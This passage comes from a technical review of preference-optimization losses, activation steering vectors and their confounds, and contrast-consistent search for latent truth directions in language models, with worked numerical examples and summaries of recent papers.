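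Minimal edits and dissimilar pairs address different failures, although they seem to conflict. Minimal edits remove unintended differences between the two responses, while dissimilar pairs make it less likely that lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the chosen one's. The best pair for both purposes differs clearly in the intended property and in little else. A refusal and a compliant answer to the same request come close to this, whereas two refusals differ mostly in irrelevant ways.

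The two groups also measure similarity differently. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues count shared tokens and edits. Razin and colleagues use the model's hidden embeddings in their CHES score, and they found that edit distance doesn't predict displacement. CLAIR's two answers also share only 43% of their distinct tokens on average, slightly more than the 39% shared by two of the model's own answers.

Still, some of the conflict is real. In Yuan and colleagues' simplified models, shared tokens make the two gradients more alike, which makes displacement more likely under DPO. An anchored loss could make minimal edits safer, and the fact that APO-zero outperformed DPO on CLAIR is consistent with this. To test it directly, researchers could measure the CHES scores of minimally edited pairs and train on the pairs with and without an anchor.

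### When the preferred answer is worse on another criterion

Even a well-anchored loss can make a model worse if the preferred answers have a fault that the comparisons ignore. In *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, Liu and Yan (2026) study "conflict pairs", in which the preferred response is worse on a separate criterion. In the HelpSteer2 dataset, the more helpful response is longer in 57% of pairs. In pairs they built from GSM8K mathematics questions, the preferred answer is the one with the more detailed explanation, and it is the incorrect one 71% of the time.

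Training on conflict pairs tends to worsen the separate criterion, while training on the other pairs tends to improve it. To predict the net effect before training, Liu and Yan divide the total difference in cost across the other pairs by the total across conflict pairs, where a higher cost means a worse result on the criterion. For GSM8K, every difference between a correct and an incorrect answer counts equally, so the ratio is about 29 / 71 = 0.4. A ratio below 1 predicts that DPO will make the model worse on the criterion, which they call constraint drift. This prediction was correct on five datasets. On a sixth, where only 2.5% of pairs conflicted, the ratio was at least 1 and harmful drift did not occur.

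Removing all conflict pairs prevents the drift, but the model loses most of what it would have learned from the preferences. On GSM8K, removing them cut the expected error rate from 36.3% to 22.5%, but the average probability of the chosen answer, counting only the two answers in each pair, barely rose, from 35.1% to 35.8%. Plain DPO raised this probability to 45.3%, but it also raised the error rate to 42.2%.

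CoDPO reduces the weight of conflict pairs, especially severe ones, until the average weight equals the ratio. It also adds an amount proportional to the cost difference to each pair's margin, so conflict pairs get smaller updates, as if the model had already partly learned them. In the main GSM8K comparison, the error rate rose by 8.2 points with CoDPO and 12.9 points with plain DPO. The chosen answer's probability reached 55.1% with CoDPO and 45.3% with plain DPO.

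The size of this improvement is uncertain. Plain DPO raised the error rate by 5.9 points in the earlier GSM8K experiment, less than CoDPO did in the main one. CoDPO also needs a separate score for every response, so it can't correct a fault that nobody measured.

These measurements also can't detect a fall in both answers' probabilities, because they include only the two answers in each pair. P and Q would look identical, since both give A 80% of the probability that A and B share. Liu and Yan therefore also had an AI judge compare the models' responses to the HelpSteer2 prompts. CoDPO won 14.1% of comparisons with plain DPO, lost 10.5%, and tied the rest.

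## Steering a model with the average difference between paired prompts

A steering vector is an average of differences between activations, so it has a direction and a length, but it doesn't determine where an activation should end up.

### The procedure

The most common method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), has four steps:

1. Write many contrast pairs. In Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, each pair is a question with two options, (A) and (B), answered once with the option that shows the behaviour and once with the other. They randomize which letter shows the behaviour, so that the vector doesn't simply capture the difference between the letters.
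2. Run the model on both texts and record its activation at one layer, at the answer letter. This activation is a running total to which every layer adds its output.
3. Subtract within each pair and average over the N pairs: v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻).
4. As the model writes, replace its activation h at that layer with h + αv. A positive strength α pushes towards the behaviour and a negative one pushes away from it.

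Later layers build on the running total, so they all receive the shift. Tan and colleagues chose the layer by testing each one on validation questions. The best layer hardly changed between behaviours.

Related methods differ in how they find the direction and where they add it. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, compares four:

| Method | Data | Direction | Where it acts |
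|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | One contrast pair | Difference at one layer | One token position |
| CAA | Many pairs | Average difference at one layer | Every token the model generates |
| Representation engineering | Many pairs | First principal component of the differences | One direction per layer |
| Inference-time intervention | True and false answers | Average difference within an attention head | The heads that best separate true from false |

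The first principal component is the line along which the differences vary most. Someone still has to check which direction along that line leads to the behaviour, because the component doesn't specify one. Inference-time intervention trains a probe on each attention head, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, and steers only the heads with the most accurate probes.

A vector built from a single pair includes anything peculiar to that pair. Averaging over many pairs reduces this problem. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that vectors built from 5 to 30 examples varied widely from sample to sample, while those built from 200 to 500 were nearly identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99.

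### A two-dimensional example

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, one for honesty and one for topic, and we have three contrast pairs:

| Pair | Honest | Dishonest | Difference | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 1.00 |
| 2 | (4, 3) | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | 0.95 |
| 3 | (2, 5) | (1, 6) | (1, −1) | 0.71 |
| Average | (3, 3) | (1, 3) | v = (2, 0) | |

The topic coordinate ranges from 1 to 6, but most of it cancels within each pair and the rest cancels in the average.

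Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, describe an activation's position along the steering direction by

κ = 2 (a − μ) · v / ‖v‖²

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages, here (2, 3). The dishonest average has κ = −1 and the honest average has κ = +1. Adding αv raises κ by exactly 2α, wherever the activation starts:

| New activation | κ before | κ with α = 1 | κ with α = 2 |
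|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 3) | −3 | −1 | +1 |
| (1, 4) | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| (3, 2) | +1 | +3 | +5 |

With α = 1, the middle activation reaches the honest average. The top one reaches only the dishonest average, while the bottom one, which was already honest, moves past every honest example in the data. Doubling α brings the top activation to the honest average but pushes the bottom one even further past the honest examples, so no single strength suits all three.

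The vector alone can't solve this, because it has a free level. Adding 10 to the first coordinate of every training activation would change the averages to (13, 3) and (11, 3) but leave v at (2, 0). Someone who also keeps the midpoint μ can set a target, such as κ = 1, and compute the strength each activation needs from its current κ as α = (1 − κ)/2, which gives 2, 1 and 0 for the three activations. This works only if κ = 1 is the right target for every token, which the pairs don't establish.

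### How reliably steering works

Tan and colleagues ran the first broad test in 2024, on 40 datasets and two chat models that are now old. They measured the gap between the logits of the two answers at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and used the slope of that gap against strength to measure success. The slope varied widely between questions about the same behaviour. On several datasets it was negative for almost half the questions, meaning the vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour.

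Some variation in steering's effect is unavoidable when the test is a choice between A and B. If the layers after the intervention were linear, the same shift would change the gap between A and B by the same amount on every question, so it would help when A was the intended answer and hurt equally when B was. Steering can work for both letters only because the later layers are nonlinear, which lets the shift's effect depend on the question. Tan and colleagues found that success often depended on which letter stood for the behaviour, even though the training pairs were balanced.

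They also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors extracted without these instructions mostly still worked, though less well on average. They transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings, which is a drawback for a method meant to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

Braun and colleagues looked for the cause in the training activations. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 behaviours and found that steering moved about a third of answers the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Changing the prompts for the training pairs didn't help much. Seven kinds of prompt produced vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but the vectors worked about equally well.

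Two properties of the training data did predict success. One is directional agreement, the cosine between each pair's difference and the average. In the example above, the third pair agrees least, at 0.71. The other is how well the two classes separate along the steering direction, which the discriminability index measures:

d′ = |mean(κ⁺) − mean(κ⁻)| / √( ½ (var(κ⁺) + var(κ⁻)) )

In the example, the honest activations have κ values of 1, 2 and 0, and the dishonest ones are all at −1, so d′ = 2 / √(1/3) = 3.5. Steering had larger effects and moved fewer answers the wrong way for behaviours with higher agreement or higher d′. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. If so, collecting more pairs of the same kind won't help.

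The index also helps choose a layer. Hundia and colleagues tested five behaviours on three newer models. A full search over 22 layers and five strengths took 110 runs per behaviour. Trying only the three layers with the highest d′ took 15 runs and achieved a median of 97% of the best possible improvement on multiple-choice questions. In free-form writing, the median was 90–100%, depending on how they built the vector. But an individual activation's κ didn't consistently predict whether steering would succeed on that free-form response. The geometry is therefore a better guide to which behaviours and layers can be steered than to which answers will go wrong.

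### Behaviour gained and capability lost

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, November 2026) measured how strongly CAA can steer a model before damaging it. The study tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, steering each in both directions on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, for a total of 56 cases.

Vectors for different behaviours have different lengths, so Raj rescaled them to a common length within each layer. Raj also reported each shift relative to the typical length of an activation, since the same shift matters less where activations are longer.

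For each case, Raj first chose the layer with the largest effect on behaviour. The strength was then the one with the largest gain that kept losses on three benchmarks of knowledge, science and common sense within a fixed budget. To be cautious, Raj applied the budget to the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. Raj then froze the settings and tested them on new questions. A setting passed if the behaviour still moved the right way and all three benchmarks stayed within budget:

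| Allowed loss | Cases with any steering | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 percentage points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 percentage points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Steering had a stable effect on behaviour. It raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the validation questions and 12.4 on the new ones. Most failures at the strictest budget came from the capability tests, since 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour. Some of these failures may not reflect a real loss of capability, because a one-point loss is hard to rule out with at most 1,500 questions per benchmark.

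Raj compared each vector with three kinds of control: random vectors of the same length, vectors built from the same pairs with the labels randomly swapped, and random vectors scaled to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. All three had average effects near zero, so the gains depended on the direction, not just the size of the disturbance. But for Llama 3.1 8B, the real vector beat at least 97.5% of the label-swapped ones in only 53% of individual settings. Random swaps rarely cancel a behaviour exactly, and rescaling the resulting vector to full length magnifies whatever remains.

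The budgets limited losses only on the benchmarks they covered. When the budget allowed a loss of three points, accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems, which it did not cover, fell by an average of 10.2 points. But each test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse, rose by 6.6% on Wikipedia text. Stronger shifts were associated with larger losses in prediction (rank correlation 0.82).

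Choosing between two answers is also easier to steer than writing one. Raj had an AI judge score free-form answers from 0 to 4 for how much of the behaviour they showed:

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. Steering away from hallucination increased it as much as steering towards it did. The table omits a few responses from Llama 3.1 because they never ended, so it slightly understates the damage.

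### Limits on length and output

Strong steering degrades text partly because models rescale activations to a standard length before each layer processes them. In the example, the topic coordinate of the activation (1, 3) is 0.95 of the total length. Adding 10v changes the activation to (21, 3), so after rescaling the topic coordinate is only 0.14 of the total length. With a large enough α, every activation points almost exactly along v, whatever the text is about.

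Norm-preserving methods rotate the activation instead, which keeps its length fixed. Rotating (1, 3) can't raise its honesty coordinate above the vector's length, about 3.16. The topic coordinate still shrinks in this two-dimensional case, but in a real model the rotation happens in one plane and doesn't change the thousands of dimensions outside it.

In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) rotate activations only at layers where the averages of the two classes have opposite signs along the steering direction. They tested eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters at angles around the full circle. Perplexity never crossed their threshold for unstable text, but it often did with angular steering, an earlier method, especially in small models.

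Dang and Ngo attribute the improvement partly to preserving the activation's length, which they argue angular steering distorts. But the formula they give for angular steering also preserves length, because it replaces the activation's component in the plane with another of the same length. Their choice of layers may therefore explain more of the improvement than the fixed length does. Angular steering also moves every activation to the same target angle, while Dang and Ngo turn each one by the same angle, so its final angle depends on where it started.

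Another anchor limits how much the model's output changes. Raj cites work by Azizi and colleagues that constrains the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions. Suppose a vector adds 2 to the logit gap between two possible next words. If the words were equally likely, the one the vector favours rises from 50% to 88%, and the divergence is 0.43. If that word already had 95%, it rises to 99%, and the divergence is only 0.06. A limit of 0.12 would roughly halve the shift in the logit gap in the first case and leave the second unchanged.

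Unlike a fixed α, a KL limit therefore adapts to the input, but it can't distinguish useful changes from harmful ones. Raj's random vectors, matched to the real vectors in divergence, disturbed unrelated outputs just as much and produced almost none of the intended behaviour.

### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

The simplest alternative to steering is to ask the model for the behaviour. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models. Each method had to make the model include one of 500 concepts in its answers to ordinary instructions, and they also measured side effects on fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics and safety. No activation method made the concept appear more strongly than a written prompt did without causing more side effects overall. One of these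 methods rotates activations without changing their norm, so preserving the norm was not enough to beat prompting. Methods that learn their intervention by training tended to do better than those that compute it directly from activations.

Steering compares best with prompting when the behaviour is broad. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), activation methods matched or beat prompting on the broadest descriptions of personality, sentiment and language. As the descriptions became more specific, activation methods fell well behind, while prompting remained about as effective as before.

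In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) suggest one reason for the gap. They took responses that a model had written under a steering prompt and ran them through the model again without the prompt. The difference between the two sets of activations, which shows the prompt's effect at each token, was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. CAA, however, adds the same vector at every token. Some existing methods adjust the strength so that every token reaches the same position along the vector, which prevents overshooting but doesn't match the effect of a prompt either.

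Their own method computes the steering strength at each token from the activation itself. One version learns to do this by minimizing the squared difference from the activations the prompt produced, so it replaces the contrast with a target. The best versions beat other activation methods and compared well with prompting on AxBench, a benchmark that scores concept, relevance and fluency. Yang and colleagues also tested one of these versions and found that it expressed concepts strongly but had more side effects than prompting. AxBench doesn't measure most of these side effects.

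Fine-tuning can do better on the same benchmark. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) used DPO to train small additions to a model's attention weights on many concepts at once, then tested the result on new concepts. It scored higher than prompting on AxBench for all six models, with 1.55 out of 2 compared with 1.32 for Llama-3.1-8B. Expressing the concept more strongly did reduce relevance to the original instruction in some models, for instance from 1.80 to 1.58 in Gemma-2-9B.

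### Is DPO a steering vector?

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO itself acts like a steering vector, which can be subtracted back out. They conclude that DPO changes how a model behaves without changing its beliefs.

The argument starts from the same last-layer geometry as Razin and colleagues' account of likelihood displacement, in which training moves the final activation along W_c − W_r. That direction is specific to one pair of tokens at one position. Jafari and colleagues point out that the geometry alone doesn't imply a common direction across examples. For longer responses, the geometry holds exactly only at the first token where the two responses differ.

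Raina and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and compared its final-layer activations with the original model's on new prompts. They averaged the changes to get a vector v*. The changes on individual prompts mostly had cosines between 0.92 and 0.96 with v*, so their directions nearly lined up. Subtracting v* from the trained model's activations almost restored the original behaviour.

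This is good evidence that one direction dominates the change near the output of that model, but much weaker evidence that the alignment is shallow. Changes in earlier layers, however complex, also reach the output through the last layer, and subtracting their average there would hide them without showing where they came from.

Cosine similarity also ignores length. Raina and colleagues write the change as α(x)v*, where the strength α(x) depends on the prompt x. If α were constant, the shift would add the same amount to a given token's logit on every prompt, making refusal more likely for both harmless and dangerous requests. Anything the model learned about telling these requests apart would have to be in α(x) or in the small remainder not parallel to v*. Either could depend on the prompt in complicated ways, and neither the cosines nor the subtraction tests for this.

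DPO may also resemble a single vector more closely when it teaches some concepts than others. For each of 150 concepts, Jafari and colleagues compared the average change made by their DPO-trained weights with the CAA vector. The two agreed best for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, and less well for concepts such as how to frame an argument.

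## What else a contrast vector contains

A steering vector built from honest and dishonest answers also contains any other property that is more common in one set than the other. Some of these properties are easy to balance between the sets, but others occur together with the behaviour or with the way the model fails.

### The algebra of a mean difference

Suppose each property k of a text adds its own direction uₖ to the activation, in proportion to a value fₖ:

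a = Σₖ fₖ uₖ

The difference between the two averages is then

v = Σₖ ( mean of fₖ in the positive set − mean of fₖ in the negative set ) uₖ

A contrast vector contains every property whose average differs between the two sets, weighted by that difference. Variation within the sets has no effect if the averages are the same.

Answer letters are a simple case, because they differ within every multiple-choice pair of the kind Braun uses. Suppose the activation has a behaviour coordinate of +1 if the answer shows the behaviour and −1 if it doesn't, and a letter coordinate of +3 for A and −3 for B:

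| Pairs in which A shows the behaviour | Positive average | Negative average | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | (1, 3) | (−1, −3) | (2, 6) |
| 80% | (1, 1.8) | (−1, −1.8) | (2, 3.6) |
| 50% | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (2, 0) |

At 80%, the vector pushes towards the letter A more than towards the behaviour. Models do have directions like this. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) deliberately builds steering vectors from the mean difference between activations for different answer positions.

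Balancing works here because researchers can assign the letters however they like. Properties that tend to occur with the behaviour are much harder to control. If honest answers are usually more hesitant than dishonest ones, the vector will also contain hesitancy unless researchers can find or write enough confident honest answers and hesitant dishonest ones.

Balancing also doesn't control how the model responds to the finished vector. Tan and colleagues balanced the answer letters, but steering still worked better towards one letter, and the favoured letter varied by dataset. Where the options were Yes and No, they balanced those words too, but steering still tended to work better towards Yes. On some datasets, the letter and the word together explained much of the variation between questions.

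### When success always has the same label

A confound can also come from the model's own mistakes. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model whether a statement follows from a premise ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). For example, if Alice is a friend of Bob, it follows that Bob is a friend of Alice, but if Alice is married to Bob, she can't be married to herself. The model answered "entailment" almost every time, so it got 99.7% of 11,427 entailment questions right and all 4,957 contradiction questions wrong.

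They tried to repair this with a vector, the average activation on 100 successes minus the average on 100 failures. The correct answer to all 200 questions was "contradiction", and the successes came from prompts that included worked examples. Every success therefore ended in "contradiction" and every failure in "entailment", so the vector contained the difference between the two labels as well as anything that improved the reasoning.

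When Yuan and Vlachos applied the vector only to contradiction questions, accuracy rose to 100%, but a model that always answered "contradiction" would get the same score. To distinguish better reasoning from a bias toward that answer, they propose cross-rule transfer, a test that applies the vector to related questions that have the same two labels and that the model already answers correctly. Better reasoning should not change those answers. On 500 entailment questions, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the number of "contradiction" answers rose from 2 to 298.

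Two other checks support the same explanation. Steering only while the model wrote its reasoning fixed none of the contradictions, but steering only at the final label fixed all of them. On three other reasoning benchmarks, adding a constant to the label's logit also gave the same accuracy as steering with the vector. On one of these, accuracy was 50% before and after steering, although every answer had switched from "entailment" to "contradiction".

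The test works only if the model starts out competent. A Qwen model in the same study had the opposite bias and wrongly answered "contradiction" to many entailment questions. Its vector pushed it towards "entailment" and raised accuracy on these questions from 45.2% to 74.2%, so the vector's label bias looked like an improvement.

How the result depends on steering strength is less clear. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength restores the contradictions without ruining the entailments, but they report 100% accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1 in their table. They document the collapse well only at 1.5, the strength they chose.

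They suggest three repairs but report no results for them:

- Balance the successes and failures across both labels. This would be hard here, because the model failed on only about 30 entailment questions.
- Remove the part of the vector that lies along the label direction. This helps only if something useful is left.
- Swap the labels in some of the examples, so that success doesn't always go with the same word.

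When the vector was made from the first principal component instead of the mean difference, accuracy on the entailment questions fell to 44.2%, nearly as far as before. The algebra would suggest this, since changing how the direction is extracted doesn't change what differs between the two sets.

### A bias vector that stops the model answering

Removing an unwanted direction has failed in a similar case. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, studied vectors meant to reduce stereotyping on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social groups. Some of its questions don't give enough information, so the right answer is "unknown". The bias score on these questions is

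score = c (2p − 1)

where c is the share of questions on which the model names a group anyway, and p is the share of those answers that follow the stereotype. If c is 0.9 and p is 0.7, the score is 0.36. Halving c halves the score to 0.18, even though the model is just as likely to follow the stereotype when it names a group.

This is largely what happened with Qwen2.5-7B. Li and colleagues computed the average difference between activations on stereotypical and other answers and removed that direction from the model's activations. The score fell in all 11 categories, by 0.143 on average. BBQ also has questions whose context settles the answer. The score for these questions ignores "unknown" answers, and it fell by only 0.020 on average and stayed level or rose in three categories. In a test on six categories, 20.8% of the model's answers to these questions changed to "unknown", which is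 always wrong for them.

They then removed an estimated "non-committal" direction from the vector, but this had no effect. They conclude that the contrast doesn't contain the information needed to separate a model's preference from its willingness to answer. A direction computed from the gradients of the answer options' logits changed the preference four times as much and distorted the answer rate one-fourteenth as much.

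The confound doesn't appear in every model. With Llama-3.2-3B, the ordinary contrast vector lowered the preference score in all six categories tested, while the share of "unknown" answers barely changed in five of them. The method gives no way to tell whether the confound will appear, so Li and colleagues recommend measuring the answer rate for each family of models.

### A rival's vector as the control

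Researchers often compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length, as Raj did. This shows that the direction matters, but not which part of it. Suppose a vector built from an instruction to apply Kantian ethics makes answers more philosophical in general, which raises their score for Kantian reasoning by 0.20, and anything specifically Kantian adds another 0.01. The vector beats a random one by 0.21, but a vector for another ethical theory might do almost as well.

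Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, therefore use the vector for a rival theory as the control. They compare Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, with utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Each vector is the average difference between activations under an instruction to apply the theory and under a neutral instruction to make a decision and explain it. An AI evaluator scores every response from 0 to 1 for how well it applies each theory. The quantity of interest is

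specificity = target's score with its own vector − target's score with the rival's vector

Any effect that the two vectors share cancels in this difference. Xu and Sun average the difference over both theories because one vector may be stronger than the other, which would raise one theory's specificity and lower the other's.

They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 32 moral dilemmas that they hadn't used to build the vectors. The table compares steering with simply giving the model the instruction:

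| Model | Specificity of instructions | Specificity of vectors | Pairs of steered responses that were identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.021 | 5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.92 | 0.012 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.99 | 0.001 | 33% |

The specificity of the vectors was reliably below 1/12, which Xu and Sun had set in advance as the smallest useful effect. A second AI evaluator reached the same verdicts on the first eight dilemmas, although its Kantian scores agreed only weakly with the first evaluator's. The last column, which doesn't depend on an evaluator, shows how often the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced the same response word for word. In Qwen, most of the identical responses on the first dilemmas were what the model wrote without steering.

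The geometry helps explain the result. Any two vectors can be written as a shared part s plus or minus a specific part d:

v_K = s + d, v_U = s − d

If the Kantian vector is (3, 0.8) and the utilitarian one is (3, −0.8), then the shared part s is (3, 0) and the specific part d is (0, 0.8). The cosine between the vectors is 0.87, and d accounts for 7% of each vector's squared length. The real vectors had average cosines of 0.85 to 0.90, and the specific part made up 5–8% of their squared length. The shared part pointed in much the same direction as the change produced by an instruction to apply an ethical framework without naming one.

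Stronger steering helped only slightly. Xu and Sun used at most half of the vectors' natural length in this test, but they also tried the full length and twice the length at the same layer. At these strengths, the pairs reached the threshold in only one model, with at most about a sixth of the effect of prompting. In that model, both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, and the Kantian one lowered it more.

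Some vectors can pass the test. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone had cosines of only 0.2 to 0.5 with each other. At twice their natural length, their specificity was 0.22 to 0.28 in all three models.

### Concepts or probable answers?

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that vectors and probes for correctness, safety and social bias mostly track how likely the model is to give each answer. Many different responses can lead to the same answer. The paper calls this set of responses the answer's basin, and the basin's mass is their total probability. If a model answers 12 in 70 of 100 attempts at a problem and 15 in the other 30, the basins for 12 and 15 have masses of about 0.7 and 0.3.

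Models usually give correct answers more probability than wrong ones, so a contrast between the two also contains a difference in probability. To separate correctness from probability, Yu and colleagues trained some probes on aligned pairs, where the correct answer had more probability, and others on conflicting pairs, where the wrong answer did. Both kinds of probe learned to score the correct answer higher. They then used the probes to choose answers to new questions. The baseline was to pick the answer whose tokens had the highest average log-probability. In all 12 combinations of four models and three datasets, the probes trained on aligned pairs did better than this baseline and those trained on conflicting pairs did worse.

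Yu and colleagues trained other probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to give the answer with more mass a higher score. With Qwen2.5-7B, these probes chose the correct answer to 78.0% of the science questions in ARC-Challenge, compared with 50.0% for the baseline.

A steering experiment on Gemma-3-4B gave a similar result. It added a single vector, computed by subtracting activations on wrong answers from activations on correct ones. If the correct answer to a new question already had more probability mass, the vector raised its log-probability more than that of the wrong answer. If the wrong answer had more, the vector favoured it instead.

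A defender of concept directions could reply that "correct" here means correct according to the dataset. When a model gives more probability to a wrong answer, it may also represent that answer as true, so a direction for what the model represents as true would reverse in the same way. The experiments separate probability from the dataset's labels, but not from what the model represents as true.

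Yu and colleagues chose the aligned and conflicting pairs with the largest gaps in mass, so mass has a large weight in the mean difference. This shows that a contrast vector built this way can be badly confounded, but it doesn't rule out a separate direction for correctness.

One of their results is also hard to explain by probability alone. They had a 3-billion-parameter model generate 128 solutions to each of a set of GSM8K mathematics problems. In the conflicting pairs, the correct answer appeared in about 26 samples on average and the wrong one in about 102. A probe that had learned only to prefer rare answers should do badly on new problems that the model usually solves. Yet the probe trained on these pairs picked a correct solution for 70.7% of 188 new problems, not far below the 78.7% for the probe trained on aligned pairs.

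The steering reversal comes from one small model choosing among fixed answers, and vectors for more specific concepts may behave differently. As a control, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) added vectors for particular concepts to Claude Opus 4.1 while asking it unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no". The vectors didn't make "yes" more common, but the model mentioned the concept more often as their strength increased. So these vectors carried specific content and didn't just make the model agreeable or unsure. This is weaker evidence about vectors for correctness, because correctness is much more closely tied to probability than most concepts are.

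Balancing the pairs would give a more direct test. With equal numbers of aligned and conflicting pairs, and gaps of the same size, probability mass would cancel in the average. If the remaining vector still favoured correct answers on new questions of both kinds, probability alone couldn't explain it.

### Choosing the opposite

What a vector contains also depends on what researchers subtract. Suppose activations have one coordinate for whether a text is positive or negative and another for how emotional it is. Positive texts average (1, 1), negative texts (−1, 1) and neutral texts (0, 0):

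| Contrast | Vector | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Positive minus negative | (2, 0) | Positivity |
| Positive minus neutral | (1, 1) | Positivity and emotion |
| Average of both minus neutral | (0, 1) | Emotion |

Which of these is best depends on the purpose. Subtracting the negative texts cancels the emotion they share with the positive ones, which helps make a model more cheerful but not more expressive.

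Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, wanted to strengthen sentiment of either kind. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that invited positive or negative responses and counted how often steering strengthened the sentiment in question:

| Method | Positive prompts | Negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive minus negative | 64% | 16% |
| Negative minus positive | 21% | 72% |
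| Conceptor | 76% | 48% |

A vector that adds positivity should weaken negative sentiment, so the low figures for the two vectors are expected. A conceptor is a matrix fitted to activations from both kinds of text together. It preserves the directions in which those activations are large and shrinks the others. The conceptor's results were more balanced, although it strengthened negative sentiment only about half the time.

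They also tested a vector of the third kind, the average over both kinds of text minus the average over random sentences. On a larger set of 500 prompts, it strengthened the sentiment 56% of the time, while the conceptor did so 68% of the time.

Xu and Sun's ethics vectors are of the "positive minus neutral" kind, and the shared request to apply a framework plays the same role as emotion in the example. Subtracting the utilitarian activations from the Kantian ones cancels that request and leaves only the specific part, d. At its natural length, d had about a tenth of the effect of prompting, no more than a random vector as long as the original framework vectors. At four times its natural length, it had 19–43% of the effect of prompting, while a random vector of comparable length had at most 13%. Scaling d further increased its effect but made responses less coherent or less accurate.

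## Finding truth in activations without labels

The vectors for correctness in the previous section came from answers that researchers had already marked right or wrong. People can't supply such labels for questions that are too hard for them to check, and a model trained on human judgments may learn to repeat human mistakes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It looks for a direction in the activations that has a property truth must have: if a statement is true, its negation is false.

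### How contrast-consistent search works

1. Answer each question both ways. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text is true and the other false, but nobody has to know which.
2. Run the model on both texts and record its activation at the last token.
3. Normalize each side separately. Subtract the average activation of all the Yes texts from each Yes text, and do the same for the No texts. Without this step, the clearest difference within every pair would be the last word.
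4. Fit a linear probe that converts each activation a into a probability of being true, p = σ(w·a + b).

If p⁺ is the probability for the Yes text and p⁻ the one for the No text, the loss for one question is

L = ( p⁺ + p⁻ − 1 )² + min( p⁺, p⁻ )²

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second, for confidence, is zero when at least one of them is zero.

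| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each term alone has a useless solution. A probe that always outputs 0.5 satisfies the consistency term, and one that always outputs 0 satisfies the confidence term. With both terms, the best constant output is 0.4, which has a loss of 0.2, so a probe can do better only by giving the two texts different outputs.

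To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and predicts Yes if the result is above 0.5. That happens exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. The prediction therefore depends only on the difference between the two activations, as Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*.

Unlike most contrast objectives, this loss doesn't leave the level free, because the consistency term anchors the sum of the two probabilities. The margin is unbounded, which is harmless if only the classifications matter. The contrast itself is the weak point, because the last two rows of the table have the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues outline a way to decide this without labels, but in their tests they used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

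### How much the pairs contribute

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, common-sense reasoning and questions about a passage. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of the datasets:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model, with its answers balanced between the two options | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
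| First principal component of the differences within pairs | 70.1% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% |

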